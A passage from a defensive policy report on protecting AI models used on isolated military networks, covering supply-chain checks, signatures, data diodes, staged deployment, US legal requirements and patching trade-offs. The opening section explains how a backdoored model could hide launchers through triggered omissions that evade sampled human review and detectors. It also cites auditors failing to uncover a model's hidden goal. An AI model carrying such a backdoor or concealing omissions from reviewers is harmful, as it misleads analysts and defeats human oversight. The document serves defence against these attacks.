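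### Obstacles for the attacker

Human review is the defence that officials mention most often, and it works best against things a reviewer can see, such as an invented fact or a strange command. It works poorly against omissions. Suppose the sorter puts 95,000 pictures a day in "nothing of interest", ten of which show hidden launchers, and analysts check 1,000 pictures from that pile at random. The chance that they find at least one launcher is

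1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 95,000)¹⁰ = 10 percent

After ten such days, the chance of finding at least one hidden launcher rises to about 65 percent, so checking samples is useful against a blind spot that is always active, but much less so against a backdoor that hides launchers only on the day of an attack. Even if the analysts find a hidden launcher, they may think the sorter missed it by ordinary mistake.

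Dillingham and colleagues mention an experiment in which auditors who could only question a model failed to find its hidden goal. Those auditors knew they were looking for one, unlike an analyst using the model for daily work. Dillingham and colleagues also expect people to delegate more to AI as it gets faster and more reliable, even if the rules still require a human to approve each strike.

Narrow permissions protect well against a rogue agent and leaks between compartments, but they do little about blind spots or flawed code. Both require only that the model read its input and write an answer, which is what it was installed to do.

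The lack of live control is a serious handicap for the attacker, who cannot correct a mistake and may never learn whether the trigger worked. The network's owners may also replace the model before the attack happens. Hidden instructions in documents give the attacker some control, but no information comes back. Some results may still be visible from outside the network. For example, if an army's launchers survive a week of air strikes, the army has some evidence that the other side is failing to detect them.

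The attacker also has to choose a trigger months in advance, without knowing how staff will use the model. Staff may crop pictures or translate articles before giving them to the model, which could remove the trigger. A common trigger could activate the backdoor by accident and expose it, while a rare one might never appear. These difficulties matter least to an attacker with a narrow aim, such as hiding one type of its own equipment that analysts are certain to look for.

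## Checking, updating and limiting models on an isolated network

Suppose an air force orders a new version of a language model for its secret network. The delivery includes weights, a runtime, templates and drivers, and no single check works on all of them. The air force needs a series of checks that starts before the supplier sends anything and continues for as long as the model is in use.

Most of these checks appear in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that Australia issued jointly with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) published it in March 2026. The guidance is for organisations of every kind, so an isolated network needs a few additions, mostly concerning how files cross the air gap.

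### What to ask the supplier for

The air force should first ask for a provenance record, which shows where the model came from and who changed it. An essay by Banerjee that preceded the IAPS report on AI integrity describes the record as a signed account of how the supplier trained the model and on what data, with a checksum at each stage. The record can reveal swapped weights but not poisoned training text, and a dishonest supplier can falsify it.

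With an accurate record, the supplier could also run all its training data back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the data includes poisoned examples, the model may react to the trigger in them, which would reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. Banerjee warns that this would take a lot of computing, that it is hard to guarantee nobody has altered the stored data, and that testers may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The air force has no copy of the data, so it would have to pay the supplier to run the test.

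The second document is a component inventory. A software bill of materials lists every package in a product, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. In July, the NSA (2026) and its partners published updated minimum contents for software bills of materials. An inventory exposes packages that nobody ordered, but it is most useful after delivery. When news broke that two versions of LiteLLM were malicious, an organisation with a complete inventory could look up whether it had either of them instead of searching its servers. An altered component can keep the right name and version number, so each entry also needs a checksum.

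### Checks in quarantine

The delivery should go first to quarantine computers that connect to neither the internet nor the secret network. Staff can check the signature there before opening any file.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. It calculates a checksum for each file in the model's folder and signs the whole list. A supplier can therefore sign the templates and settings as well as the weights. In the experiment by Arif and colleagues, only a signature on the whole bundle blocked the attack. The tool accepts ordinary keys and certificates, so a quarantine computer can verify a signature without going online. The air force should get the supplier's key by a separate route, for example when signing the contract, because someone who can replace the files in transit might also replace a key sent with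 them.

A signature check stops tampering between the supplier and the buyer but, as NCSC-NZ and its partners point out, not changes made before publication.

If the model is in a format that can run code, staff should convert it to one that holds only weights. This keeps programs hidden in the file from reaching the secret network, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. Converting the file usually requires loading it, which may start a hidden program, so staff should do it on a computer they can wipe afterwards. The supplier's signature won't match the converted file, so the air force has to sign that file with its own key. Smith and Ingram noted that compression can change a model's behaviour, so staff also need to test the exact version that people will use.

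The next step is to run scanners, which find known malware and some suspicious model files, but the joint guidance warns that the effectiveness of specialised tools can be hard to verify. An attacker can also hide pieces of a program among the model's weights, which ordinary antivirus software may not scan. The pieces do nothing until other software reassembles them, so staff should check the scripts and runtime that come with the model most carefully. Trimming or compressing the weights may destroy a hidden program, but often reduces the model's performance.

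Staff then run the complete system on a separate test network, with the same templates, runtime and type of chip as the secret network. They measure its accuracy, apply backdoor detectors and watch for attempts to open connections or change files. They should also set the test computers' clocks to future dates, since a date can be a trigger. These tests catch general sabotage and poorly hidden malware but miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody tries. Published detectors have also worked much better on familiar kinds of backdoor than on new ones. Staff also need to protect the stored answers they use for comparison, because an attacker who alters them can make a bad model look normal.

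Quarantining the delivery for a few weeks gives other customers time to discover a problem, but this won't help with a version made only for this customer.

### Crossing the gap

The air force can carry the approved files in on a drive or send them through a one-way link, often called a data diode. In a typical design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the secret side. The secret side has nothing that can send light back, so no setting or software flaw can reverse the flow. The sender also gets no confirmation that a file has arrived intact, so staff on the secret side have to check it against its checksum. A standard checksum is 64 characters long, so somebody can carry it in on paper.

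If the link completely replaces removable drives, it stops the method GoldenJackal used at the embassy in Belarus, where the attackers needed a drive to carry information out before they could send in suitable programs. The link does not stop a compromised model, because the model travels in the permitted direction.

Under Shirey's strict definition, a network with such a link no longer has an air gap. An air force that wants to keep the air gap can get a similar effect by carrying data in on write-once discs and destroying them inside. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) confirms the NSA's role in testing cross-domain products and has the agency set requirements for them through an interagency committee.

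### Staged use, permissions and logs

After installation, the air force should record the approved version in a registry and refuse to run any other. Banerjee recommends regularly checking the weights in use against a reference checksum. This detects whether an administrator or visiting engineer has replaced the weights, but it doesn't detect a malicious chip or runtime extension.

The new model can then run beside the old one for a few weeks, while staff rely only on the old one and investigate important differences. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes official advice from May 2026 to start AI agents on lower-risk tasks. Suppose the trial covers 20,000 pictures and a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000. The chance that the trigger comes up at least once is

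1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 86 percent

Staff would still have to notice the wrong answer. If the trigger is a marking that the enemy paints on its launchers only when war starts, a peacetime trial will never include it.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from problems the tests missed. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes the best current practice as assuming that a model will misbehave and limiting the harm it can do. The program running the model should not be able to alter the weights, templates or logs, and an agent should have only the tools its task requires. This reduces the harm from prompt injection and malicious code, but not from what the model omits.

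Logs should record each request, the documents the model read, its answer and the exact model version that produced it. Logs don't prevent an attack, but if someone identifies a trigger months later, staff can search for it and re-examine the affected reports. The logs will contain secrets from many compartments, so they need at least as much protection as the documents.

Finally, somebody should review anything the model helped write before it leaves the network. Omissions are easier to find if the reviewer starts from the original documents rather than the model's draft, though this uses up much of the time the model saved.

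The table shows how well each of these defences works against the main routes into the network. "Stops" means the defence blocks the route if staff apply it properly, "helps" means it catches some cases or limits the damage, and "misses" means it has little or no effect.

| Route | Records and signatures | Safe formats and scanning | Tests and staged use | One-way link | Narrow permissions | Logs and output review |
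|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a removable drive | Misses | Helps | Misses | Stops | Helps | Helps |
| Weights replaced in transit | Stops | Misses | Helps | Misses | Helps | Helps |
| Code in a model file that the supplier signed | Misses | Stops | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Tampered runtime update that the supplier signed | Misses | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Poisoned training data | Misses | Misses | Helps | Misses | Helps | Helps |
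| Malicious accelerator chip | Misses | Misses | Helps | Misses | Misses | Helps |
| Insider who alters the installed model | Helps | Misses | Misses | Misses | Helps | Helps |
| Instructions hidden in imported documents | Misses | Misses | Helps | Misses | Helps | Helps |

Nothing in the table stops poisoned training data, a malicious chip or hidden instructions. Against these, the air force depends on several partial defences, and a single backdoor may get past more than one of them.

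### What US law requires

The joint guidance is only advice. It follows NSA guidance on deploying AI securely (April 2024) and protecting AI data (May 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes both. The NSA likewise only "encouraged" defence organisations to adopt the 2026 advice on agents.

The binding rules come from Congress and the president, and most of them order officials to write further rules. The defence authorisation act for 2026 has several such provisions. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires an AI security policy for the whole defence department that covers code hidden in model files, tampering with models, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys, covering counterfeit parts, poisoned data and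 insiders. The department must then write the framework into its purchasing rules, which would bind contractors, and must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) sets up a Pentagon team to assess major AI systems.

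The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, addresses the central question in the Anthropic dispute. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can forbid unannounced changes, and an isolated network can enforce that ban on installed copies. But officials who approve a new version can't read what has changed in it. The memorandum therefore depends on the standard test methods it also orders, which are much harder to produce than a contract clause.

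| Rule | Whom it binds | Deadline | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The Defense Department | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August | No published policy or report |
| Section 1513 | The department, and later its contractors | Status update by 16 June 2026, none for the framework | Unknown |
| Section 6601 | The NSA, which must write the guidance | None | Unknown |
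| Section 1533 | The department | Assessments by 2028 | Not yet due |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Security practices and test methods to reviewers by 3 October 2026 | Unknown |
| NSPM-12 | Agencies with national security systems | Several, for revising existing rules | Unknown |

*Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, notes that the June deadline under Section 1513 has passed but does not establish whether the department delivered its update. Officials may have met the deadline by sending classified documents to Congress or the White House.

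Section 1513 is meant to extend the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity, and that programme shows a clearer sign of difficulty. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase on 13 July 2026 and began a review to reduce the burden on companies. The AI framework may therefore have to build on certification rules that are changing.

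A classified network that runs AI is already subject to binding rules on access, logging and encryption. NSPM-12 makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the interagency committee decides otherwise, and the NSA director can order emergency action on a threatened system. However, no binding rule on how to accept or reject a model's weights has been made public.

### RAND's security levels

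RAND, a policy research organisation, published the best-known scale for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It ranks an AI company's security by the strongest attacker that the company could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who pick easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations.
5. The most capable states in their highest-priority operations.

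A supplier of models for classified networks should expect the fifth kind of attacker. RAND thought reaching the fifth security level would take years and probably need government help. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out what that level requires in practice.

The scale measures protection against theft. Some of its measures also protect integrity, because keeping intruders away from the weights stops them from replacing the weights. But a company could reach the fifth level and still train its model on poisoned public text, because the text comes in through normal data collection. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity that defines levels of security and gives developers concrete advice. They recommend that NIST write voluntary frameworks and that intelligence agencies test AI companies by trying to break in. Section 1513 partly addresses this gap by requiring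 protection in proportion to the harm from theft or tampering. Until an integrity scale exists, a buyer who asks for "level 5" should separately specify how the supplier must check its training data.

### Isolation and patching

During these checks, the isolated network runs software with known flaws. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, cites a Google report that hackers now use language models for this. It also quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who says that AI is worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. Delays in installing patches are therefore becoming more dangerous, while the number of patches is growing.

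Installing fixes quickly can itself disrupt a network. On 17 November 2026 an internal network that the NSA uses for classified communication went offline. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed this to urgent patching after the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA (2026) mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true if the maintenance included the patches. Officials said there was no sign of an attack. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials see a general risk of downtime when organisations repair flaws in a hurry.

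An illustrative calculation shows the conflict. Suppose that the air force carries updates into its network 12 times a year, at regular intervals, and considers moving to 52. A repair that comes out at a random time now waits about 15 days on average for the next transfer. With weekly transfers it would wait 3.5 days. But suppose that each transfer also has a 0.1 percent chance of bringing in something malicious that the checks miss. The chance of at least one bad delivery in a year is

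12 transfers: 1 − 0.999¹² = 1.2 percent

52 transfers: 1 − 0.999⁵² = 5.1 percent

Which schedule is safer depends on how likely attackers are to use the unrepaired flaws. If 20 serious flaws become public each year, their waiting times add up to 304 days with monthly transfers and 70 with weekly ones. Weekly transfers therefore remove 234 days of exposure and add 3.9 percentage points of risk. If both kinds of attack would do equal harm, weekly transfers are worth it when attackers have more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of exploiting a given flaw on a given day:

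0.039 ÷ 234 = 0.00017

A server on the internet could easily exceed that after a flaw becomes public, but a well-isolated network might not, because the attacker also has to cross the air gap.

The calculation assumes that each transfer is equally risky whatever it contains. If the risk comes from the individual files, carrying the same files in 52 batches instead of 12 adds little risk. Weekly transfers would probably shorten testing and quarantine, which would raise the risk per transfer above 0.1 percent.

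The air force can update different parts of the system on different schedules. Programs that open imported documents and pictures should be fixed fastest, because an adversary can get files to them without breaking into the network. New model weights can usually wait, since they mostly improve answers and seldom fix a security flaw. Staff should test each urgent fix on a copy of the system before installing it, and keep the old version ready to restore.

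Pentagon policy favors updating model weights quickly. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which aims to give the department new models within 30 days of their public release. A month is enough for scanning and ordinary tests, but it leaves little time for other users to discover a problem or for staff to compare the old and new versions in actual use.

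### Shared components among several suppliers

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to bring in advanced models quickly from multiple vendors. Staff then have more deliveries to check, but they can also compare the models' answers. The joint guidance recommends such comparisons but notes that their cost may make them impractical for lower-risk work.

The comparison fails if one compromised component can change all the answers in the same way. In the earlier example, each model had a 1 percent chance of being compromised, and any two had a 0.01 percent chance of both being compromised. Now suppose that two models run on the same runtime, which has only a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that an attacker controls both answers becomes

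1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) = 0.11 percent

That is 11 times higher, even though the runtime is much less likely to be compromised than either model. Adding a third or fourth model on the same runtime would hardly lower the figure.

The number of contracts is therefore a poor measure of independence. The eight companies that Military & Aerospace Electronics lists for the classified networks include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which run data centres for other companies' software, and Nvidia, whose chips many models run on. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that national security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own. NSPM-11 also orders exchanges of data and models between agencies. These would save work but could spread one bad adapter or dataset to many offices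 whose systems otherwise have little in common.

Staff can compare two suppliers' component inventories and mark every item that appears on both. They can then check the shared items more thoroughly, or run the second model on a different runtime and another maker's chips. Using a second runtime and chip type costs more in training, spare parts and repairs, so it makes most sense for the few tasks where a wrong answer could do serious harm before anyone noticed.
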